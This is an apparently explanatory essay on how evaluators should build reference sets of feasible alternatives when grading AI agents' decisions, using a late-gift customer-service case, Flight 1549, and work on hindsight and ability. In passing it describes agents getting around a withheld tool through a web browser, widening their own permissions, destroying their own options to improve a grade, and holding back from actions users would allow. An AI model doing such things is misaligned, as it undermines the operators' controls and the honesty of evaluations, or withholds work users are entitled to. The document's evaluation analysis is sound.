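A purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time may find it in earlier orders or ask the manager. If it can't access the earlier orders, it can still ask the manager. Wang and colleagues build their model around this kind of choice.

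A reviewer can make two mistakes here. One is to cross out B and conclude that the express courier was out of reach. That would also remove F, the route through the supervisor, and if we set E aside for now, the shortfall would fall from 75 − 40 = 35 to 65 − 40 = 25. The other is to keep B at 90 because the agent could have got a courier somehow. Going through the supervisor adds a delay and might fail, so the reviewer should value F separately, at 75.

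General-purpose tools make feasibility harder to judge. Suppose the customer-service agent has no booking tool but could use its web browser to book a courier on a public website. If nobody thought to build a booking tool and the agent's rules let it buy services online, the booking is feasible. If the retailer left the tool out to stop the agent from booking couriers, using the browser would bypass that restriction, and the reviewer should treat the booking like the $300 refund.

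An agent may be able to widen its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* explains that its agents must ask before writing outside the project folders because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. A reviewer shouldn't treat options an agent could have gained this way as feasible.

### Time: noticing, deciding and acting

Alternative C, waiting for an outside supplier, takes two hours, and the courier's cut-off is in 15 minutes. It fails however quickly the agent decides. Closer cases depend on the time the agent needs to notice the problem and choose a response, as well as the time it needs to act:

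time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time until the deadline

An air accident shows how much the first two can matter. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of birds soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the captain landed the plane on the Hudson River. Could he have returned to an airport?

The online copy of the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (NTSB, 2025) describes 20 attempts by pilots in a flight simulator to reach LaGuardia or nearby Teterboro Airport, starting just before the engines failed. Investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots immediately turned towards an airport, and they landed successfully in eight (53%): five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six at its runway 22, and one of two at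 Teterboro.

Investigators had briefed those pilots on the manoeuvre, but the real crew had to work out how much thrust they had lost and what to do about it. Investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in one attempt at runway 13, the runway with the best record, and that attempt failed.

One run can't prove that a return was impossible after a 35-second delay. But 35 seconds doesn't seem too long to allow for the crew to react and decide. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the emergency checklist five seconds later. About a minute after the strike, he told air traffic control that he didn't think they could reach LaGuardia. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident.

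Airbus, which made the plane, told investigators that a return to runway 13 was "technically feasible", according to DNAinfo (2010), a local news site. But it added that the captain would have had to decide almost instantly, with no time to weigh the risk of missing the runway and crashing into a crowded neighbourhood. "Turn back at once" therefore doesn't belong in the captain's reference set. An evaluator who wants to include a return has to start it when the crew could have understood what had happened.

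In the same accident, the crew's checklist was too long for the time available. Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, but the plane never got above about 3,060 feet. The crew completed only about a third of it and never reached the part about landing on water. The captain did, however, start the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine, without waiting for the checklist. The NTSB found that this improved the outcome because it kept the plane's electrical power and flight protections working. A reviewer who rejects a procedure as too long should still check whether the agent could have taken its most useful steps.

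An AI agent may decide within seconds but take longer to notice a problem. If the customer-service agent checked its messages only every five minutes, the one spare minute in F could easily pass before it noticed. The 15 minutes in the running case start when the agent learns that the gift hasn't shipped.

### Budget: options that compete

Alternative D, the full search of the returns log, needs more tool calls than the agent has left. A search of only the most recent returns might fit, but it is a different option with a lower chance of success, so it needs its own value. The agent would also have to save enough calls to act on whatever it found.

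Options that each fit within a budget can also exceed it together. Asking the supervisor takes ten minutes, and so does checking which store has the gift, so an agent with 15 minutes can do either but not both. If the reviewer screens the two options one at a time, both will pass.

This does no harm as long as they remain separate entries, because the shortfall uses only the best one. It becomes a problem when a reviewer says that the agent should have asked the supervisor and then, after a refusal, checked the stores. The same mistake can be hidden in an option's value. F's fallback, the substitute, fits into the remaining time, but a reviewer who raised F's value because the agent could check the stores after a refusal would be counting the same minutes twice. Each entry should therefore be a complete plan, including its fallbacks, and the reviewer should keep a running total of what the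 plan uses.

Whether two options conflict can depend on how the system handles waiting. The figures above assume that the agent has to stay in the chat until the supervisor replies. If it could work while it waited, it could check the stores during the same ten minutes. Wang and colleagues' model allows this, which changes when an agent should ask. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, but an agent with one more task to finish should ask immediately and do that task while it waits. As a result, the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

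The supervisor's time is limited too. Wang and colleagues imagine two agents, one with an urgent task whose missing information is probably in the records, and one with a less urgent task whose information probably isn't. If both ask the same supervisor, the supervisor should answer the urgent question first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Wang and colleagues then add a minor task that only the supervisor can resolve. Answering the less urgent question first becomes better (7.36 instead of 7.65), because the agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer and leave the supervisor free for the minor task.

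An evaluator who looks only at the late gift can't see these effects, but they change the value of F. If another agent's question is ahead in the queue and adds ten minutes to the wait, the supervisor will reply after the cut-off, so the agent can still ask, but asking won't get the gift there on time.

### Feasible and acceptable

Military planners also screen their options. Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, planners check each course of action (a candidate plan for a mission) for suitability, feasibility, acceptability, distinguishability and completeness, then war-game the plans that pass against likely enemy actions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the main US doctrine on the subject, describes planning as working out how to use military capabilities in time and space to reach objectives "within an acceptable level of risk".

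Roughly, a plan is feasible if the force has the time and resources to carry it out, and acceptable if the likely gain justifies the cost and risk. For Flight 1549, the failed simulator run suggests that a return to LaGuardia wasn't feasible once the crew had taken time to decide. The NTSB also notes that a direct return would have crossed Manhattan and put people on the ground at risk, so it might not have been acceptable even if the plane could have made it.

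A reviewer who wants to drop an option as "unrealistic" may mean that the agent couldn't have done it or that it would have been a poor choice, so it helps to ask the two questions separately. A planning staff can discard an unacceptable plan to save work, but a grader should usually keep an unattractive but feasible option and give it a low value. If that value is right, the entry won't affect the shortfall, and if the reviewer has exaggerated the risk, someone else can still see the entry and correct it.

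Permissions are an exception. The reviewer doesn't need to judge whether a forbidden action was worth the risk, because the person who set the rule has already decided that the agent may not take it.

### Real limits and assumed ones

People also assume limits that don't exist. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa warn about this in *Smart Choices*, a popular book on decision analysis. A summary by Admired Leadership (2024) gives their advice as "Challenge real (physical) and assumed (psychological) constraints." This is useful for someone looking for ideas, but the division is too simple for grading, because a refund limit in an agent's instructions is a real constraint even though it isn't physical.

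A better test is to ask what would have happened if the agent had tried:

1. If something would have stopped the attempt, such as a rejected payment or a missed deadline, the limit is real.
2. If the attempt would have worked but broken a rule set by someone with the authority to set it, the limit is also real.
3. If the attempt would have worked and broken no rule, the limit is assumed, and the option stays on the list.

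If the limit is real, the reviewer should also ask whether someone could have lifted it or acted for the agent in time. If so, asking that person is an option. Anyone who wants to remove an entry should have to name the rule, missing tool, deadline or budget limit that blocks it. "They would never have allowed it" isn't enough, as the corporate team with the "too crazy" strategy found.

| Supposed limit | If the agent had tried | Who could have helped in time? | Result |
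|---|---|---|---|
| $100 refund limit | Rejected payment or broken rule | Perhaps the supervisor | Drop A |
| No courier tool | No booking | The supervisor | Drop B, keep F |
| Two-hour supplier wait | Missed cut-off | Nobody | Drop C |
| 12 tool calls left | Unfinished search | Nobody | Drop D |
| Gift due tomorrow | Late gift, but no broken rule | The customer | Add "ask if a later day would do" |

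The agent could also have asked the supervisor to approve a full refund, but this can't change the grade. If the supervisor approves, the outcome is worth 60, and if the supervisor refuses, the agent can still send the substitute, worth 65. Asking therefore can't be better than sending the substitute in the first place.

The limit in the last row is an assumption. The reviewer and the agent both treated tomorrow's deadline as fixed, but only the customer knows whether it is. For a birthday present, it may well be. The new entry's value should reflect how likely the customer is to give each answer.

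The test is hardest to apply when nobody has written the rule down. Pochampally compared pairs of scenarios with the same proposed action. In one scenario the user had asked for the action, and in the other the user had asked for something narrower. For example, an agent could move a meeting after the user said to move it, or after the user only asked for a list of calendar conflicts. The models took the action 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't asked for it. Three computer-science students who judged the same scenarios were more permissive, and most of them would still have let the agent act in 8 of the 12 cases.

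Three students are too few to show what users in general want, and a cautious model may be right to hold back. But the gap suggests that agents sometimes treat an action as prohibited when the user would allow it. If the reviewer doesn't know what the user would allow, the safest entry is "ask", which needs no special permission.

Written rules are much easier to apply. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy in plain language, they chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. A written rule can still be less strict than it looks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes joint doctrine as official advice and puts the commander's judgment above it, so a planner who treats every procedure in the doctrine as binding is assuming limits it doesn't impose.

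With A, B, C and D ruled out, the shortfall is still 45 because E remains on the list. The agent had the permissions, tools, time and budget for E, but it didn't know which store had the gift.

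## What if the agent lacked the information an option depended on?

Alternative E, shipping from the one store that has the gift, passes every check so far because none of them covers what the agent knew. Chakraborty and colleagues' formal test doesn't cover this either.

### The safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, asks whether a woman called Maisy can open a safe if she doesn't know the combination. The combination is 448-961-5237, and she can dial any number, including that one.

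Schwarz thinks Maisy can open the safe in one sense but not in another. She can open it *effectively*, because one of the things she can do would open it. But she can't open it *transparently*, because although she has the skill and the opportunity, she doesn't know which of the many things she can do would work.

Suppose that opening a safe would prevent a tragedy, and Maisy knows that some number would open it but not which one. Nobody would blame her for leaving it shut. Schwarz explains this by pointing out that judgments about what people ought to do are supposed to guide them. Telling Maisy to open the safe is useless advice, while telling her to dial 448-961-5237 is good advice only because it gives her the number she lacks. Schwarz admits that someone could insist that Maisy ought to open the safe and is blameless for failing. A grader doesn't need to settle that dispute, because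 the shortfall is supposed to measure how badly the agent chose.

Luck doesn't change the answer either. Schwarz argues that even if Maisy happened to dial the right number on her first try, she still couldn't open the safe in the transparent sense. So if another copy of the customer-service agent found the right store by chance, that wouldn't make E a fair alternative.

Schwarz also describes Dotty, who is in a room with three doors. She thinks all three are locked, but one isn't. If she tries a locked door, an alarm will ring and the unlocked door will lock too, so she can get out only by luck. Without the alarm, she could set about getting out by trying each door in turn.

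A grader can spot an entry like E by asking whether an agent that chose it would know what to do next. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz imagines that you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but can't tell which is which. You can be certain that one of your two choices would lead to your eating the blueberry, but if you decided to "eat the blueberry," you still wouldn't know which berry to pick up. In the same way, an agent that decided to "ship from the right store" wouldn't know what to enter on the order form.

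### One plan for all the situations that look the same

Logicians who study games have a formal version of this idea. They use *strategy* to mean a conditional plan that gives an action for every situation that could arise. As *Uniform Strategies* (2012) explains, a player with imperfect information can't follow every strategy, because she can't choose different moves in situations that look the same to her. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) gives the condition in symbols. Let q ∼ q′ mean that the agent can't distinguish situation q from situation q′. A strategy σ is *uniform* if

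σ(q) = σ(q′) whenever q ∼ q′

Suppose the retailer has 20 stores, and its stock system shows that one of them has the gift but not which one. There are 20 possible situations, and they all look the same to the agent. "Ship from the right store" isn't uniform because it requires ordering from a different store in each situation, so the agent can't follow it.

"Ship from store 7", however, is uniform, because the agent would place the same order in all 20 situations, and it works if the gift happens to be in store 7. "Dial 448-961-5237" is uniform for the same reason, so requiring uniformity isn't enough to rule out options that depend on hindsight. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) distinguishes *objective* ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from the actual situation, from *subjective* ability, which requires one that succeeds from every situation the agent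 considers possible. Maisy has the objective ability to open the safe but not the subjective one. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) similarly separates knowing that some strategy works from knowing of a particular strategy that it works. Maisy knows that some number opens the safe, but she doesn't know which one.

Subjective ability is too strict a requirement for a reference set. Asking the supervisor to book the courier fails 60% of the time, and it still belongs on the list. A grader should require a single plan for all the situations that look the same, and then average its value over them. If the gift is equally likely to be in any store, and the agent can still send the substitute after a failed order, "ship from store 7" is worth

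(1/20) × 85 + (19/20) × 65 = 66

It is worth 66 even if the gift was in store 7. This closes a loophole, since a reviewer who has seen the full stock records could replace "the right store" with the name of that store and supply a valid witness. The agent could have taken those steps, but it had no reason to expect a result worth 85.

The reviewer therefore removes an entry if the agent lacked the permission it required, but usually has to reword the entry and lower its value if the agent lacked the information.

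Memory also affects what an agent can tell apart. An AI agent may read a record on Monday and no longer have it in view on Friday. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems as personal assistants in 60-day simulated lives. In 49.5% of the 2,096 failures, the system had obtained all the key facts in time. For five of the systems, the researchers could also check the last input received before the deadline, which still contained the key facts in 35.5% of 1,295 failures.

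A grader has to decide whether to count everything the agent ever read as information it had, or only what was in view when it chose. In *OptionWorld*, an agent could reopen an old record without using its reading allowance, so it could easily look up a fact it had forgotten. If old messages disappear for good, only what remains should count.

### Plans that don't look ahead

The same rule applies to decisions that unfold over time. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, study problems such as how much stock to order in each period when future demand is uncertain. They require a plan to be *nonanticipative*, which means the action in each period depends only on what the decision maker knows at the start of that period. If two possible futures have looked identical so far, the plan must choose the same action now in both. For example,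 the size of this month's order can depend on whether demand fell last month, but not on whether it will fall next month.

Evaluators often break this rule without noticing. They read the whole record, find the action that would have worked best given how things turned out, and grade the agent against it. The cost of this mistake is the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much better a decision maker would do on average if someone revealed all the unknown facts before the choice:

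value of perfect information = (average of the best value in each situation) − (best average value of any single plan)

In the late gift case, the agent doesn't know where the gift is or whether the supervisor would agree to book the courier. Suppose someone tells it both. If the supervisor would agree, which has a 40% chance, the agent should ask and get 90. Otherwise it should ship from the right store and get 85. The average is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 85 = 87. Without this information, the agent's best option is to ask the supervisor, which is worth 75. The value of perfect information is 87 − 75 = 12.

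A grader who uses hindsight charges the agent for those 12 points. The agent's $50 credit was worth 40, so its shortfall is 75 − 40 = 35 against the best plan it could have followed, but 87 − 40 = 47 on average against the best action in hindsight. In general:

average hindsight shortfall = fair shortfall + value of perfect information

Even an agent that made the best choice, asking the supervisor, would have an average hindsight shortfall of 12. The shortfall would be zero after a yes and 85 − 65 = 20 after a no.

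The penalty that hindsight adds doesn't depend on what the agent chose. If several agents face the same decision many times, hindsight will make them all look worse but won't, on average, change their ranking. But if an evaluator compares agents that faced different decisions, an agent that handles confusing cases will look worse than one that handles clear cases, even if both choose equally well.

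### Correcting a benchmark that sees the future

People use hindsight benchmarks partly because they are easy to calculate. One problem that Brown and colleagues study has ten ordering periods, 19 possible levels of demand and three possible ordering costs. To find the best nonanticipative plan, which bases each order only on what is known at the time, they would have to solve about a trillion smaller problems. Finding the best orders is simple if they assume they know all the demands and costs in advance.

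Brown and colleagues keep the easy calculation but subtract a *penalty* for using foresight. They prove that

average value of any nonanticipative plan ≤ average over futures of the highest (reward − penalty)

provided that the penalty doesn't, on average, charge a plan that never looks ahead. The right-hand side is then a ceiling that no honest plan can beat. If the penalty is zero, the ceiling is the average value with perfect information, which was 87 in the late gift case.

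The ideal penalty cancels the benefit of foresight exactly. At each step, it is the value of carrying on given what the hindsight planner knows, minus the value of carrying on given what an ordinary planner would know. For asking the supervisor, it works like this:

| Supervisor's answer | Probability | Result | Penalty | Result minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 90 | 90 − 75 = 15 | 75 |
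| No | 0.6 | 65 | 65 − 75 = −10 | 75 |

The average penalty is 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0, so an agent that asks without knowing the answer loses nothing on average. Similarly, "ship from store 7" gets a penalty of 85 − 66 = 19 when the gift is there, which lowers its value to 66. After every entry is adjusted this way, the highest value is 75 in every situation, so seeing the future doesn't help.

The ideal penalty uses the value of the best plan, which is what the analyst wanted to find out, so in practice analysts have to estimate that value. In one of Brown and colleagues' inventory cases, demand starts high and may fall. A simple ordering rule cost about $111 on average, while a benchmark with a rough penalty cost $92, so the rule looked as if it might be wasting as much as $19. When they compared the two, they saw that the benchmark cut orders just as demand was about to drop and so avoided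 paying to store unsold goods. The rough penalty was too small to offset the benefit of that foresight.

Using a better estimate of future costs in both the rule and the penalty then gave a new rule that cost $107.50 and a new benchmark of $107. No nonanticipative rule could cost less than about $107, so the original rule cost roughly $4 more than necessary. These figures are estimates from 1,000 simulated runs.

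A benchmark can mislead even when it has only some of the information the agent lacked. Brown and colleagues also tested one that received each period's demand only as it arrived, but had access to whether the underlying level of demand was currently low, medium or high, which a real planner never observes. Without a penalty, this benchmark was still far too optimistic. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, note that perfect information is quite valuable in many problems. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) applies the penalty method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and warns that perfect-information bounds can be "quite loose" there.

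Penalties need a model of what might happen and how likely it is. For a single decision with seven alternatives, valuing each alternative as a plan is simpler and gives the same answer. Penalties are more useful for long tasks that an evaluator can simulate many times but can't solve.

### Alternative E as a plan

E needs a new description that the agent could act on: "check the stores, ship if one has the gift, otherwise send the substitute." The agent will know what to do when it reaches each step.

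Suppose each check takes one tool call and 75 seconds. In ten minutes the agent can check eight of the 20 stores, so it has a 40% chance of finding the gift. The plan is worth

0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 65 = 34 + 39 = 73

It also fits within the agent's limits. If all eight checks fail, the agent has four tool calls and five minutes left. It needs two calls and four minutes to confirm that the substitute is in stock and order it, and it can tell the customer afterwards.

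Once E falls from 85 to 73, the best entry is F, asking the supervisor, at 75. The shortfall is therefore 35, compared with 50 on the reviewer's original list. The question about a later delivery day, which the last section added, still has no value and could change this. If the agent could check more than ten stores, or had good reason to start with certain stores, for example because they usually carry this kind of gift, its chance of success would be above 50% and E would be worth more than F.

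### Ignorance the agent could have fixed

A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and drop E because the agent didn't know where the gift was. This wouldn't change the grade while F is on the list. But if no supervisor were on duty, dropping E would reduce the shortfall from 73 − 40 = 33 to 65 − 40 = 25, and the grade would no longer count the agent's failure to look.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, argue that designers of AI agents pay too little attention to *epistemic actions*, which improve the evidence for a later choice. For example, a person solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube around to see the other side, which makes the next move easier to choose even though it brings the puzzle no closer to a solution.

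Searching for a missing fact is the most familiar epistemic action, but an agent can also reorganise evidence it already has or do something to see how the world responds. If the customer-service agent had a stock list with thousands of rows that might contain the answer, sorting it by product would be a feasible option. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan describe an agent in a simulated science lab that builds a circuit to find out whether a material conducts electricity. A reviewer who considers only searching will leave some feasible options out of the reference set.

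To decide whether an epistemic action is worthwhile, they use a standard rule from decision theory:

net value of gathering evidence = (expected value of the later decision with the new evidence) − (cost of getting it)

The agent should compare the value of checking first with the value of committing immediately. With no supervisor on duty, sending the substitute straight away is worth 65 and checking the stores first is worth 73 before any penalty for checking, so checking is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 8 points. The rule can only rank actions the agent's tools allow. If the agent has no way to look up a store's stock, it can't check the stores, and its ignorance is a valid excuse.

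*Before Agents Decide* is a position paper with no experiments, but *OptionWorld* has some evidence on how often agents miss information they could have had. Its agents could inspect only a limited number of records and could also use a separate tool to compare two records. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 80 failures and found 35 in which the agent lacked key facts at the deadline. When they went back to saved states and tried the comparison tool, it retrieved the missing facts in 15 of the 35. In five of those 15, the agent had learned something new from the same tool earlier in the run.

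In a small follow-up, they gave one of the systems the facts from such a comparison and let it continue from three saved points. At two of them, success rose from none of three attempts to all three, so the missing facts seem to have mattered. At the third, most of the results were too unclear to score.

The agents may not have been at fault in all 15 cases. They had one comparison a day and had to choose which two records to compare. The test shows that the right comparison was allowed and would have worked, but not that the agent had any reason to pick that pair. Maisy had the same problem with numbers. Someone who has read the whole run may also suggest fixes that the agent had no reason to choose. A fairer alternative is "compare the two records that looked most relevant", with a value that reflects the chance of finding the answer.

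As with the request to the supervisor, a reviewer should value a search by its chance of success rather than by what it would have found. Checking the stores is worth 73 whether the gift was in the third store on the agent's list or the twelfth.

### Showing the grader only what the agent had

Telling graders to ignore hindsight isn't enough, as the heart-surgery experiment by Aiyer and colleagues showed. It is safer to withhold the later information.

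Zhang and colleagues do part of this in *OptionWorld*:

1. They hide the identity of the AI system, its earlier scores and the labels that give the final outcome.
2. Two language models review each record separately. They identify the actions that show the agent had recognised a problem or tried to solve it.
3. For each of these actions, the reviewers may cite only evidence that the agent acquired before taking it. A program checks the order.
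4. Zhang and colleagues add the outcomes only after sealing the reviews.

In a batch of 792 paired judgments, the two reviewers agreed 99.1% of the time on whether the agent had recognised the problem and 92% of the time on whether it had taken a suitable action. The reviewers were consistent, but both could still have had the same hindsight bias.

The reviewers still see the whole record in order, including events after the action they are judging, and the agent's own notes may describe how things went. This suits *OptionWorld*, which aims to find where a task stalled over many days. An evaluator grading a single decision should instead cut the record off at the decision point.

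Graders can check what information the agent had only if someone saved it at the time. Zhang and colleagues had the systems' exact inputs for only two of their three runs, so they excluded the third when checking which facts were still in the input. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan note that a list of tool calls doesn't show why the agent made them. They recommend recording the decision the agent was facing, the evidence it had before and after each epistemic action, and what it expected to learn.

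Cutting off the record makes feasibility harder to judge, because whether the agent could take a step depends on facts the agent may not have known. For example, the ordering system may have been down without the agent noticing. One solution is to have a reviewer with the full record check permissions, tools, time and budget, while a second reviewer, who sees only what the agent saw, assigns the values. The first reviewer has to word the list of options carefully, because an entry such as "check store 7" would reveal where the gift was.

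## Does an option count if the agent's earlier choices or limited skill put it out of reach?

The customer-service agent had 12 tool calls left, so the reviewer dropped alternative D, the search of the returns log, which takes 40. But suppose the agent had started the conversation with 60 calls and wasted 48 of them by looking up the same order again and again. It could have afforded D if it had been more careful. (Assume that log searches are quick, so the 15-minute cut-off isn't a problem.)

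### Limits the agent created

The reviewer could put D back on the list at its full value of 78, reasoning that the agent's own choices put it out of reach, or leave D off and grade the repeated lookups separately, at the earlier decision point where the agent made them.

Leaving D off is better, because restoring it can charge the agent twice for one mistake. Before the waste, the best available plan was D, worth 78. Afterwards it was F, asking the supervisor, worth 75, so the waste cost 3 points. The agent then gave a credit worth 40, which cost another 75 − 40 = 35. The two charges add up to 38, which is exactly what the agent lost overall:

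(78 − 75) + (75 − 40) = 78 − 40 = 38

If the reviewer grades the waste and also restores D, the total becomes 3 + 38 = 41, which counts the 3 points of waste twice.

The double penalty is small here because F is nearly as good as D. Suppose instead that no supervisor was on duty and the agent had no way to check the stores. The best remaining entry would be the substitute, worth 65, so the waste would have lost the agent 13 points. If the agent then sent the substitute, it would have made the best choice still available. Restoring D would still give that choice a shortfall of 13, on top of the 13 for the waste.

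Restoring D also uses hindsight. When the agent was repeating its lookups, it didn't know that it would need 40 calls later. If only one conversation in ten needs the log search, and the waste loses 3 points in those and none in the rest, the expected loss was 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. Two agents that wasted the same number of calls deserve the same penalty for it, even if only one of them later needed the log search.

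The philosopher Douglas Portmore makes a similar point about obligations in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*. He describes Alejandra, who promised her father that she would enlist in the Navy on her birthday. The day before, she enlisted in the Army, so she can no longer join the Navy. Portmore says she no longer has an obligation to join it, although she may have one to apologise. Options and obligations both belong to a particular time and change as the agent acts.

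However, somebody has to grade the earlier decision too. If an evaluator grades only the last choice in each conversation, an agent can improve its grade by destroying its own options. For example, an agent that did nothing until the courier's cut-off had passed might have no option left better than the $50 credit, so giving the credit would produce a shortfall of zero. Koon's exception for the driver who is too drunk to swerve covers the same problem. An evaluator who can give only one grade should move the decision point back to before the waste and compare complete plans from there, which puts D on the list and counts the waste once.

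### Options the agent wouldn't carry through

An agent may also be able to take every step of a plan but likely to give up halfway. The usual example in philosophy is Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. Jackson and Pargetter gave a well-known version in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986).

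A graduate student asks a professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it. Suppose the three results are worth 100, 60 and 0.

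*Actualists* judge an act by what the agent would go on to do. They say she should decline, because agreeing would lead to 0 and declining to 60. *Possibilists* judge an act by what the agent could go on to do. They say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her.

Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, but it seems to contradict itself. According to a passage from their paper in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), actualism implies that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write the review, though she can't do both. They reply that if she did say yes and write it, she would no longer have a reason to say no, because that reason was that she wouldn't write the review after saying yes.

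A reference set can avoid this problem by listing only complete plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits the philosopher Lars Bergström with the requirement that alternatives be mutually exclusive. Complete plans meet it, but "say yes" and "say yes and write" don't, because the first is part of the second. The grader still has to decide whether "agree and review" belongs on the list. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's own warning that selecting the options is separate from evaluating them. If "agree and review" stays on the list, a professor who declines has a shortfall of 100 − 60 = 40. If it is removed, her shortfall is zero.

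Neither answer works in every case. Keeping the entry penalises her for declining, when agreeing would have left the student with nothing. But if graders always treat what an agent would do as fixed, bad motives become an excuse. In Portmore's example, Alice is about to give her love rival, Betty, a glass of arsenic. Drain cleaner would injure Betty badly but not kill her. One version of actualism compares each act with what the agent would do otherwise, so it implies that Alice ought to serve the drain cleaner. Portmore calls this absurd, because Alice could just as easily give Betty water.

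Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* bases an agent's options on what she controls now. It proposes that her options at a given time are the actions that are "scrupulously securable" by her at that time. Roughly, an action is securable if she would carry it out provided that she formed the right intention now, and she is capable of forming that intention. Alice would serve water if she intended to, so serving water is an option. Whether reviewing the paper is an option for the professor depends on why she would fail to do it. It is an option if a firm intention today would get the review written. If she would put it off however sincerely she intended to write it, reviewing is not an option, and she should decline.

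The encyclopedia entry notes that weak character isn't the only possible cause, since ignorance or a lack of dexterity can also stop someone from finishing. This makes the idea useful for AI agents. Take alternative E, in which the agent checks eight stores and sends the substitute if none has the gift. Suppose the agent tends to lose track of the second part and gives a $50 credit when the checks fail. The plan is then worth

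0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 40 = 58

instead of 73. That is less than the 65 for sending the substitute straight away. With no supervisor on duty, the shortfall is 33 if the reviewer assumes that the agent would follow the whole plan, and 25 if the reviewer assumes that it would forget.

Most writers on Professor Procrastinate assume that there is a definite fact about what she would do. *Probabilism*, a paper on the same debate, assumes instead that the future is open, and claims to reconcile the two camps' intuitions. Probabilities suit AI agents because they may behave differently each time they run from the same point. If *q* is the chance that the agent remembers the substitute once it has adopted the plan, E is worth 58 + 15*q*, which is better than sending the substitute immediately if *q* is above about 0.47.

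Because *q* applies only once the agent has adopted the plan, a reviewer could estimate it by writing the plan into the agent's notes and running the case from there several times. Using the rate at which the agent adopts the plan without help would excuse the agent for choosing badly, as actualism excuses Alice.

### How reliable does an agent have to be?

An agent can also do its best and fail. Someone who hits the bullseye once in 20 throws is able to hit it in one sense, but it would be odd to criticise them for missing. A reviewer who calls an agent "able" to do something therefore needs to say how often it would have to succeed to count as able.

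Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how much this matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was much shorter, at just over three hours according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* and four according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a large gap for that earlier model too, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80%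 horizon of 27 minutes.

Suppose a retailer's courier-booking program has broken, and a coding agent has until tomorrow morning to repair it or hand the fault to an engineer. The repair would take a human expert eight hours. A working program is worth 90, a failed repair 40, and handing the fault over 75. If the agent counts as able to make the repair when it has at least a 50% chance of success, the repair stays on the list of alternatives at 90. If it needs an 80% chance, the repair is dropped and the best remaining alternative is worth 75. The same agent's grade therefore differs by 15 points depending on the threshold.

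Rewording the entry as an attempt solves most of this problem, as it did for the order that might not go through. "Try to repair the program" is worth

*p* × 90 + (1 − *p*) × 40

where *p* is the chance of success. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. With horizons of three hours and 16 hours, the odds are 4 to 1 at three hours and 1 to 1 at 16, which makes them about 1.8 to 1 at eight hours, or *p* ≈ 0.64. The attempt is then worth 72, slightly less than handing over the fault. It would need a 70% chance to match it. The reviewer still needs a threshold for ignoring tiny chances, but the grade no longer jumps when *p* crosses a line.

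METR warns against treating task length as the time the agent needs. Task length measures difficulty, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A reviewer shouldn't rule out a repair that would take a human eight hours just because the deadline is six hours away.

### Why an average doesn't settle one option

The 64% is a rough average over software tasks, but a reviewer needs the agent's chance of success on one task, which can be very different. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the repair could easily be one the agent would almost always manage, worth nearly 90, or one it would almost never manage, worth little more than 40.

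The horizons are also uncertain. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its task set at the time, and according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took humans eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The estimated growth rate of horizons hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Naam's four hours were off by that much, the true 80% horizon could be as low as 1.7 hours or as high as 9.2, so the eight-hour repair might pass the stricter bar after all.

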